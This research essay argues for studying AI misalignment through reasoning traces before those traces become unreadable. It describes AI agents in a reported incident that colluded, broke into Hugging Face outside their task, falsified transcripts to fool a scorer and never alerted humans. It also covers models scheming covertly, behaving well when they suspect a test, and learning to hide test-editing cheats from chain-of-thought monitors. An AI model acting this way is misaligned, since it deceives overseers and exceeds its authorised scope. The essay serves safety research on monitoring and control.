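Astra's results show that traces can become less informative from one model to the next, and researchers keep finding new causes. One, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), is training with rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted. Still, the loss may be slow or partial, in which case rushing could do more harm than good. Much of the gap between Astra and its predecessor closed when Astra wrote more. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability after it accidentally graded traces, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis. According to Schulz, two things slow the drift away from readable language: developers usually penalise a model during RL for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and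 models still have to write answers people can understand. He warns that the penalty could also encourage models to hide meanings in normal-looking text.

Readable models will also remain available after newer ones become opaque, since anyone can keep the weights of an open model and study its traces ten years later. But researchers risk losing readable traces from the most capable models, whose misbehaviour could do the most damage. Even a partial loss could remove the most useful information first, as *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests it did with Astra.

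### Whether later AI researchers could do the work

AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. If they can do a year's work in a week, people could save effort by waiting. This is a good reason to postpone many projects, but a weaker one for trace-dependent work, because even fast AI researchers cannot study evidence that no longer exists. It may even strengthen the case for doing trace-dependent work first, since the other projects will take less effort later.

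The objection would hold if later researchers could manage without traces. Schulz, for example, proposes training a separate model to translate internal reasoning into text, but he leaves open how anyone would check that the translation was accurate and not just plausible. Handing the work to AI systems also requires trusting them. Schulz points out that relying on one AI system's word about another's safety requires separate evidence that the first is competent and trustworthy. Reading its traces is one way to get that evidence, so people have to do some of the work before delegating the rest.

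Less would be lost by postponing research if developers stored traces along with the weights of the models that produced them. Later researchers could then rerun the models and change their inputs, which they can't do with stored text alone. For most closed models, only the developer can store the weights, because outsiders don't have them.

### Whether the findings carry over

The hardest objection to answer is that findings about readable models may not apply to opaque ones. Even if researchers learn from traces why current models cheat on programming tasks, a successor that reasons in its internal vectors might cheat for different reasons. Schulz accepts that his whole agenda would become irrelevant if a fundamentally different kind of system replaced reasoning models before AI reached dangerous capabilities. He notes that ordinary chatbots were the leading design for only about two years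 before reasoning models overtook them.

How long a result stays useful depends on what it is about. Techniques for reading traces are useful only while the traces are informative. A finding that a particular flaw in a training task teaches models to cheat is likely to last longer, because the developer may use the same task to train the next model. Runs labelled with what the model was trying to do could also remain useful for testing tools that don't read text. Researchers can already study how well results transfer, without waiting for opaque models, by checking whether findings from one generation of models hold for the next.

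### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much these objections matter. All the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a team has two year-long projects, one worth 10 that needs traces and one worth 12 that doesn't. Each year there is a 40% chance that the traces stop being useful. Starting with the more valuable project gives an expected value of 12 + 0.6 × 10 = 18, while starting with the trace-dependent one gives 10 + 12 = 22.

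The difference of 4 is the 40% risk multiplied by the 10 the team could lose. It doesn't depend on the value of the other project, so the trace-dependent project should go first even if the other is worth 100. This assumes the team will finish both and the other project loses no value by waiting. If there is time for only one, the team should choose the project worth 12. If a year's delay would reduce that project's value by more than a third, that project should go first.

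The objections reduce or eliminate the advantage of starting with the trace-dependent project. If the traces are only partly lost and that project would still be worth 5 afterwards, starting with the other project yields 20, so the advantage shrinks from 4 to 2. If the project's findings become worthless as soon as the traces do, starting with it also yields 18, and the order makes no difference. The case for starting with it therefore depends as much on its results keeping their value as on the risk of losing the traces.

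Suppose the team has a long backlog of trace-dependent projects worth 10 each and completes one a year. It can start on them at once, or spend the first year on preservation work, which cuts the yearly risk from 40% to 20% but produces nothing else. Over four years, starting at once yields an expected 10 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216) = 21.8, while preservation yields 10 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) = 19.5.

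| Years available | Start on the backlog at once | Spend year one on preservation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.8 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 23.1 | 23.6 |
| 10 | 24.8 | 34.6 |

Preservation comes out behind over four years, about even over five and clearly ahead over ten. But that is only if preservation lowers the risk during the first year, before the team has finished the work. If the risk stays at 40% for that year, preservation doesn't come out ahead until the ninth year.

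A field has a better option than a single team does, because one group's preservation work can protect everyone's traces. With ten teams, one could work on preservation for the first year while the other nine worked on their backlogs. Over two years this yields 90 + 80 = 170, compared with 100 + 60 = 160 if all ten ignored preservation. Even if the risk doesn't fall until the second year, the field's total is higher by the third, at 198 compared with 196. This is a reason for some teams, but not all, to start preservation work immediately.

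### What published agendas put first

Korbak and colleagues, writing in July 2025, start with measurement. They ask developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and deployment. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training.

Schulz's October 2025 roadmap works backwards from a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In his safety case, the developer first shows that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without using its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning there.

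To establish the first part, evaluators test for dangerous capabilities while preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. If the model reasons in its answer instead, evaluators can overestimate what it can do without written reasoning, so Schulz suggests limiting answers to a few tokens or a single letter. They can also underestimate this ability, because extra tokens sometimes help models even when the tokens are meaningless filler. Evaluators should therefore supply filler, and fine-tune the model on the task in case it is underperforming on purpose. Bürger and colleagues' results suggest also testing the harmful part of a task separately from the rest.

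Schulz sets a strict standard for monitoring models in wide use. If any prompt lets a model evade the monitor, the developer should assume the model can evade it, since the model may find the method described in ordinary text, including published research. A monitor used only in testing before release can meet a lower standard, because the developer controls what the model sees.

The roadmap also set up seven prediction markets, with resolution dates from January 2026 to July 2030. Two ask when some or all of the leading AI systems will no longer be reasoning models, and two ask when some or all leading reasoning models will use neuralese. The other three ask when researchers will demonstrate a form of encoded reasoning in a leading model:

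- linguistic drift, where the model develops a language that people can't read;
- steganography, where it hides its reasoning in text that looks normal;
- alien reasoning, where it uses concepts that human experts can't follow.

The markets on encoded reasoning count only behaviour that appears without special prompting and improves the model's performance. None of the seven covers how much a model can do without writing anything, so all of them could miss a decline like Astra's.

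Schulz says that evaluators can start testing dangerous capabilities without traces immediately, but he chose to work next on methods for preserving monitorability. Davies and Bearman, writing in November 2026, put disclosure first. They list five conditions for useful monitoring and ask developers to report an indicator for each, but they don't prescribe how to measure the indicators, so that the methods can improve. When several indicators worsen together, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed.

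All three agendas put measuring or protecting monitorability ahead of using traces to study misalignment. This makes sense for some groups, since everyone benefits from their work. But if every group did it, the field would spend the years when traces are most informative studying the traces themselves, and would learn little about why models misbehave.

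## Using reasoning traces to study misalignment

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Its actions alone often don't show whether it is misaligned. For example, a coding agent that wrongly reports that it has fixed a bug may have misread the test results, or it may have known that the tests failed and claimed success anyway. If it misread the results, developers need to train it better on test output, but if it lied, they need to find out what made it lie. The reasoning trace can often show which happened, because agents tend to comment on results before they report them.

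A trace can also contain evidence that is missing from the model's actions. A model may write that it suspects it is being tested, in which case its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it would act in ordinary use. It may also consider an option and reject it. If an agent doesn't warn a human, for example, its actions alone don't show whether it decided against doing so or never thought of it.

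Researchers have relied on this kind of evidence both in a planned experiment and in an investigation of a real incident.

### The anti-scheming experiment

A model is scheming if it pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing a different goal. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of whether training can prevent this, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Models at the time had little opportunity for elaborate schemes, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

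They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read written principles and reason about them before it acts. The principles prohibited covert actions and required the model to report violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it could not comply. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* adds that the training combined imitation of examples with RL, and included examples meant to keep the models from refusing ordinary requests.

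The researchers tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different people had built these using different methods, so the models could not pass by recognising their training tasks. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In a separate set of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell by only about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two reductions differently, so they are not directly comparable, but it says it does not fully understand why the second was smaller.

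#### What the traces added

A model that has stopped scheming can produce the same test results as one that has learned to hide it better. The researchers therefore read the reasoning traces and found that the models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and did so more after the anti-scheming training. OpenAI also saw these statements increase after ordinary RL unrelated to scheming.

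The researchers edited the traces to find out whether these remarks affected behaviour. Removing the suspicion of a test from a trace made covert actions more common, and adding it made them rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

Training could lower a model's measured rate of covert action just by making the model suspect tests more often. Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 15% when it doesn't, and it suspects a test in 15% of runs. Its overall rate is 0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 15% = 13%. If training only raises suspicion to 60% of runs, the overall rate falls to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 15% = 7.2%, although the model behaves no better when it doesn't suspect a test. More suspicion alone could not bring the overall rate below 2%, so a fall to 0.4% would mean training had changed something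 else too. Estimating the two rates for a real model requires traces, and even then a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

The traces of the remaining covert actions also showed some models citing the anti-scheming rules correctly and breaking them anyway, and others misquoting the rules to justify deception. The Decoder reports that models sometimes worked out the appropriate action in the trace and then did something else. Repeating the rules more often would probably not have helped, because these models had not simply forgotten them.

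Two further experiments tested how durable the training was. In one, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Anti-scheming training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back. In the other, they took a model that had been through the safety training and trained it further for performance alone. Deceptive actions became more common again, and the model referred to the written principles less often. The drop in references is visible only in the traces. It suggests that the model misbehaved more because it consulted the principles less, although both changes could have a common cause.

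Traces are less reliable for judging deliberative alignment because this training teaches a model what to write about in them. OpenAI says that reading a model's goals from its reasoning works only without optimisation pressure on the trace. A model that has learned to cite principles will cite them whether or not they determine what it does. The causal edits are better evidence than the citations because they show a change in behaviour.

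Without the traces, the researchers would have seen a thirtyfold improvement and had much less reason to doubt it. They concluded that the field is unprepared for models that can tell when they are being evaluated or trained but whose reasoning nobody can read.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The experiment used scenarios that researchers had designed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during an evaluation, and outside investigators later examined the agents' reasoning.

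In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

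*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what its three authors found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

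#### Why the agents attacked

The attack looks strange from the actions alone. Agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours of starting the message board, more than two days before the attack. They could apparently have submitted those flags for full marks, so they had no apparent need to steal answer keys, which would otherwise be an obvious motive.

The agents' reasoning and messages show why they didn't. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in an unintended way. They were trying to fool this scorer, and they hoped to find out how it worked by searching Hugging Face's systems. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check.

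The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive expressed in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
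| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of them were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The broad finding is still useful for prevention. Better protection for answer keys would have done little about agents that already had the answers, whereas removing the impossible tasks would have removed much of the reason to cheat.

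#### What the agents knew

In smaller samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that they were doing something outside their task, and the investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was allowed. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

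Ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did, though a few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and asked on the message board for permission, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others wrote that there was no user to tell. A developer could test whether an easy way to report problems would change this. The traces provide only a weak reason to try it, because the agents that mentioned having no way to report had not looked for one.

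#### Altered records

Agents altered about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them, to show false commands or results in the record of their actions. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests. They found no transcript in which an agent used many alterations to achieve a larger goal, though they could not rule out subtler cases. At least 20% of agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, or around 50% under looser criteria. In the cases the investigators saw, the aim was always to fool the scorer.

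*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) concludes that the agents were already trying to edit what a monitor would read. This is true of the transcript as a whole, but less true of the reasoning. The investigators searched for agents planning to manipulate their own chains of thought and found no evidence of it. Researchers usually trust the record of actions more than the reasoning trace, but here some of the actions were false, and agents described the tests openly in their reasoning.

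The investigators don't know why the agents didn't alter their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. One of their guesses is that OpenAI's practice of not training on chains of thought taught the model that scorers ignore them.

#### What remained unsettled

The terms of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Nearly all the transcripts were from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned message boards during training from May onwards and broke into more of the company's systems after 13 July.

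The investigators also could not run the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could read that an agent joined because its peers had, but they couldn't rerun it without those peers to see whether it still joined.

No one could have read all the transcripts in six days, as many were millions of tokens long. The investigators read selected parts and left most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents made errors that people took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent under study had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Since copies of Sol had taken part in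 the attack, the investigators could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis were misleading them.

### Studies worth running now

#### Following a model through training

Both cases leave open where the misaligned reasoning comes from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether specific RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it appeared suddenly.

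Researchers can study how misaligned reasoning develops by using snapshots, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. They would put every snapshot through the same scenarios and record when a line of reasoning, such as "the task is impossible, so cheating is acceptable", first appears, and whether it comes before or after the cheating. If it first appears between two snapshots, they can examine the tasks the model trained on in between. They can then retrain from the earlier snapshot without the suspect tasks and see whether the reasoning still develops.

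In the Hugging Face incident, agents took orders from strangers on a message board. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in some circumstances, which might explain this behavior. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing model snapshots from before and after that training.

Rare behaviour takes many runs to study. If a model acts covertly in 13% of runs, researchers need 22 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At 0.4%, they need 748. Testing ten snapshots of the model would take 220 runs at the higher rate and almost 7,500 at the lower one, and explaining the behaviour takes many more cases than one. Studying a model before safety training has made the behaviour rare therefore takes fewer runs. The developer has to plan to save those earlier snapshots during training, because it can't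 recover them later.

#### Editing traces

Researchers can use the anti-scheming study's edits to test other claims about a model's motives. They stop a trace just after a sentence that seems to explain the behaviour, then delete or replace the sentence and let the model continue many times from there. They compare how often it misbehaves with and without the sentence. As a control, they also need to change an unrelated sentence of similar length, since any interruption might affect the model.

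Editing a reasoning trace is better for confirming a cause than for ruling one out. For example, researchers could delete an agent's remark that its peers are joining an attack. If the agent then joins less often, the remark had an effect. If it joins just as often, its peers' participation may still have influenced it, because the model may restate the idea a few lines later, or the idea may have already shaped the reasoning before the deleted sentence. Bürger and colleagues found that influences can bias a whole trace without appearing in it.

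Changing a model's activations provides a check that does not depend on the text. Henry describes a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios built to tempt it to misbehave. The model never took the misaligned action, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of the scenarios. When Anthropic's researchers altered the activations to weaken that suspicion, the model misbehaved in 0% to 5% of cases in most settings, and in up to 8% or 9% with some alterations. Random alterations did not have this effect. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, which would be less worrying than if the model were deliberately behaving well for an audience. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from a change in the rate of misbehaviour, so they would still need to look at what the model wrote.

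#### Varying the situation

Many tests of scheming use a few dozen scenarios at most, which makes it hard to tell which feature of a scenario caused the behaviour. *SchemeArena* (2026) generates scenarios by combining separate factors, so researchers can change one at a time. It also varies whether the prompt hints at scheming and how specific the hints are, to distinguish models that scheme unprompted from models that can do so only when instructed. Its monitor applies a list of criteria to the agent's trace.

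The same approach would suit the questions from the Hugging Face incident. Researchers could test all eight combinations of whether the task is possible, whether other agents are present and whether there is a way to report problems. The traces would show whether an agent that failed to report a problem had considered doing so.

### What an archive should contain

Researchers can do these studies later only if someone keeps the necessary material. To count how often something appears in the traces, they need only the text. To edit a trace and let the model continue, they need the exact model version, the full prompt, the tools and the generation settings. To compare the trace with the model's internal computation, they also need the activations.

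Henry argues that nobody could see inside the model during the Hugging Face incident, and that neither report mentions activations. He accepts that recording everything a model computes is infeasible. A hypothetical model of plausible size, with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, would produce 2 megabytes of activations per token. The activations for a million-token transcript would take up 2 terabytes, compared with a few megabytes for its text.

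Developers don't have to store activations if they archive the weights and the exact text. Anyone with both can run the text through the model again and recompute the activations, apart from small numerical differences, when they want to study a particular case. OpenAI's encrypted research model might still be useful for this if the company allows access. Without the model, researchers can't recompute the activations for the 1,300 transcripts.

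The method of selecting transcripts also matters. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With these, the investigators could trace at least 95% of the board's messages to their authors. They also discovered the altered records on that visit. An archive should therefore include the rule for selecting transcripts and a random sample of ordinary runs for comparison.

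OpenAI and Apollo have released full sample transcripts from their study. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) draws on transcripts and screenshots that users have posted online. These posts come from real use, but users share what strikes them as strange, so the collection can't show how common the behaviour is.

### How readers can be misled

Traces are easy to over-interpret because they look like a person's thinking. The anti-scheming study found words that had drifted from their normal meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, but "illusions" had no stable meaning and turned up in phrases such as "disclaim illusions". A reader who expects scheming could easily read it into such phrases. Wijk and colleagues had the same difficulty with an agent whose trace described keeping a method private to avoid a "service patch". This might have meant hiding the method from the people who would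 fix the flaw, or it might have been a remark about software. They also left one passage out of their report because they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

Readers can guard against this by writing down the most ordinary explanation of a passage and asking what evidence would distinguish it from the alarming one. Similarly, on the 0 to 9 scale in *Scheming in the wild*, a post scores low if other explanations are at least as plausible as scheming, and higher scores require a transcript or screenshot that makes mundane explanations less likely. If the model is available, editing the trace and seeing how the model continues is a better test than getting a second opinion.

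Selection bias is a more serious problem. If researchers study only the misalignment that models write about, they may learn about the least dangerous kind, because a model that hides its aims well will not be in the sample. This is less of a problem for models before GPT-6 Astra, because they had little control over their traces and could not easily keep a plan out of them. A trace that shows no misalignment is weaker evidence of good intentions when it comes from Astra than from an earlier model, and a study of Astra's visible misbehaviour may miss more.

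Researchers can measure some of the misbehaviour they would miss by reading traces alone if they first identify misbehaviour from actions and then read the traces. If the actions in 50 runs clearly show cheating and 10 of the traces don't mention it, those 10 deserve the most attention. This method can't detect misbehaviour that shows in neither the actions nor the trace, as can happen with sandbagging.

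### Who gets to read them

Few outsiders can do any of this with the most capable closed models, because developers often provide only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may include an agent's decision to continue but omit that it called the attack out of scope. Researchers also can't edit a summary and feed it back to the model. Apollo could do its part of the anti-scheming study because OpenAI gave it rate-limited access to the original traces of o3 and o4-mini during the project.

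The Hugging Face investigators had more access than that, but could publish little of what they read. Their private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of original reasoning. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their wording. *OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's own report for containing almost no verbatim reasoning. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called for the same access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

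Access also depends on whether the developer's employees can talk to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One was Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper on monitorability, whose job included working with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. Mikita Balesni, the paper's second author, wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about helping investigators.

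A developer with real secrets to protect can still allow outside research. It can keep the traces on its own premises, as OpenAI did, and let outsiders choose the search criteria. It can also run the outsiders' experiments on the preserved model and return the results. The Hugging Face investigators got a broad set of transcripts only on their third visit and never got to run the model.

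## Training methods that keep reasoning readable

Outside access to traces is of little use if training has taught the model to leave out the evidence. A developer trying to prevent cheating can cause this by lowering the model's reward whenever an effective monitor flags cheating in the trace. When OpenAI tried this in an experiment, the model learned to cheat without writing about it.

### What happened when OpenAI penalised the reasoning

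*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes agents that had to change a small code repository until it passed all its unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. The researchers first monitored OpenAI's most advanced model at the time while it was still in training. They used a weaker model, GPT-4o, as the monitor and prompted it to look for cheating.

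During training, the agent discovered two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the tests skip themselves. Both left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could find each use with a text search and check how many the monitor had caught. The monitor caught 60% when given only the agent's actions and final output, and 95% when also given the trace. The trace helped most with the early exit, raising the share caught from 40% to 93%.

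The researchers then trained a less capable model on similar tasks and let it edit the unit tests, although the prompt told it not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This measure didn't depend on the monitor, which now saw only the trace. With ordinary training, the agent cheated more and more, but it did so openly in its trace. By halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case.

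In a second version of the training, the agent earned a reward only when its attempt passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. This agent wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated often, and the monitor caught almost none of it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) prints one of its traces, in which the agent discusses at length why a counter called "succession" might be wrong. The agent then replaced the test's check on that counter with a line that does nothing.

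Baker and colleagues also compared this training with using the same monitor only as a filter. They left the ordinary agent's training unchanged and discarded any solution the monitor flagged, allowing up to 32 tries. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions and cheated no more than the ordinary agent. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among the penalised agent's accepted solutions rose quickly, while the ordinary agent's stayed low. But by the middle of training, the ordinary agent often couldn't produce a solution that passed the monitor.

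A developer could in principle stop training before the agent starts to hide its cheating. But the researchers could see when the hiding began only because they had built tasks where they could count cheating independently. Nobody can do that on most real tasks, so when the alarm rate falls, a developer can't tell whether the model has stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it.

The agent in the experiment cheated in an easy way, by editing tests, and a monitor that could see its actions would have noticed. More elaborate cheating might require reasoning that the agent couldn't leave out of its chain of thought.

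### Why the cheating survives the penalty

The penalty misses cheating that the model doesn't write about. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard task, a model cheats openly 45 times, cheats silently 5 times, solves the task honestly 5 times and fails 45 times. Without the penalty, 55 attempts earn a reward. With it, only 10 do: 5 silent cheats and 5 honest solutions. Reinforcement learning makes both more likely in the same way, and whichever is easier for the model to find will tend to grow faster. If the task were harder and the model solved it honestly only once, five of the six rewarded attempts would be silent cheats.

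The example also shows why the penalised agent improved at first. The penalty removed the reward from 45 of the 50 cheating attempts, which made honest work more rewarding by comparison. If the monitor caught every cheat, penalising its alarms would be the same as penalising cheating. But training involves so many attempts that even a monitor missing one cheat in twenty leaves the model many undetected cheats to learn from.

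Baker and colleagues point out that including a monitor in the reward is a way of supervising a model's reasoning steps, and here it made the steps less informative. This complicates an older view, held by many AI safety researchers, that supervising the steps is better than supervising only the results, since a model rewarded for results can reach them by bad means. Baker and colleagues suggest that supervising only part of the trace might keep some benefits of both approaches, but they did not test this.

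OpenAI recommended that developers not put strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning traces of frontier models until someone finds a way to do it without teaching concealment. It advised extreme caution even with light pressure. Developers who want to show users reasoning that complies with their content policies can have a separate model summarise or clean up the trace, so that the original need not comply. Following this advice can still reduce a model's capability or make it more expensive to run.

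### How training on the answer changes the reasoning

A developer can follow that rule and still change the trace, because training the final answer also affects the reasoning before it. Researchers call this spillover. *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) penalised models in toy environments for certain content in their outputs but not in their reasoning. The content disappeared from the reasoning too, even when it was relevant to the task. For example, a model penalised for admitting in its answer that it had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in its trace.

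This can happen in two ways. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that becomes less likely to write "I skipped the tests" in its answer can become less likely to write it anywhere. Second, reinforcement learning usually assigns the score for an attempt to every token in it. If traces that mention cheating tend to lead to answers that admit it, the low score for the admission also discourages the preceding trace.

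Rohin Shah, a co-author of Google DeepMind's work on when models need their traces, commented that the cheating in these environments was easy and probably took little or no reasoning. He added that there was only one task, so the model could learn a narrow habit suited to that task. On the second point, a later study by Hadida and others found that obfuscation learned from supervising outputs can carry over to tasks the model hasn't seen, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026).

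Proposed remedies try to separate the reasoning from the answer. A commenter on the research note suggested giving them separate vocabularies, so that a penalty on a word in the answer would not directly affect the token for that word in the reasoning. The model would still use the same layers for both. A developer could avoid sharing weights by using one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, and applying penalties for the answer's content only to the second. This would require training and running two models. The reasoning model would still have to learn from whether the task succeeded, so its reward must exclude any score for how the answer reads.

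Developers can use fewer resources by keeping one model and applying the penalty only to the answer's tokens when updating the weights. The penalty then no longer acts directly on the trace, but it can still change the trace indirectly through the shared weights. A developer could measure how much each effect matters by training the same model with and without this restriction and checking how often its traces still mention the penalised content.

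Spillover may already affect commercial models. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do. He suspects the main cause is that Anthropic's models don't separate reasoning sharply from output and sometimes think in the output, so training on the output also affects their reasoning. Outsiders can't check this without the original traces and details of the training.

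### When developers graded traces by accident

The rule against grading traces is also harder to follow than it sounds, because large developers train on many kinds of task built by different teams, and one mistake in a grader's input is enough to expose the trace to grading.

In 2026, OpenAI built a system to detect when training had accidentally graded a model's reasoning, and ran it on past training runs. OpenAI found that some of the models that grade an agent's work had also received the agent's reasoning. This affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's disclosure.

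OpenAI based its finding of no clear harm on other evidence besides its monitorability tests. It compared scores from graders given the trace with scores from graders not given it, and found no easily measurable difference. A grader with the trace and one without it agreed about as often as two graders without it whose prompts differed slightly. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded traces, usually on more samples than the accident had affected in any released model, and found no noticeable change in the properties it measured.

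Redwood's reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would have had about the risk from these models. His remaining worry was about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the graded attempts, and graders marked it down only then. They would have marked down 1.5% × 0.1% of attempts, or about 15 in a million. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) The average difference between graders would be too small to notice, and the monitorability results would not change because the tests don't measure such remarks. Yet the training run might be large enough for the model to learn to leave them out. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed this sort of evidence at perhaps 3%.

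Losing the model's unprompted remarks would matter more for research than for catching misconduct. If the model later tried to do something harmful, its trace would probably still show it, but researchers would lack the remarks that could reveal that it had bad aims. OpenAI's experiments measured other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and the reviewer asked for versions that measure whether grading suppresses rare admissions.

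Anthropic has reported several incidents. Redwood Research lists three:

- A technical error exposed the traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
- An earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.
- Opus 4's traces were open to grading apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this.

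Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 returned to the subject, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Redwood Research adds that Anthropic did not rely much on traces in its safety arguments at the time, so protecting them was not a priority. The same post, published before OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. Outsiders evidently can't tell from a model's behaviour whether its developer has graded the traces.

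Checking takes little work by comparison. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random inputs to the grader. The sample has a more than 99.9% chance of including a reasoning trace if 8% of all inputs contain one, but only about a 1% chance if 0.01% do. To catch rarer errors, a developer can change only the reasoning in finished attempts and see whether the score changes. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

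The Mythos error could also serve as an experiment. A reader of Redwood's post quoted a passage saying the error was limited to computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a few science and engineering environments, and asked whether the model controls its reasoning traces differently elsewhere. Anthropic could test this by comparing those areas with software engineering. It could then make the same comparison in a model the error did not affect, to account for other differences between the areas.

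### Training a model to be more monitorable

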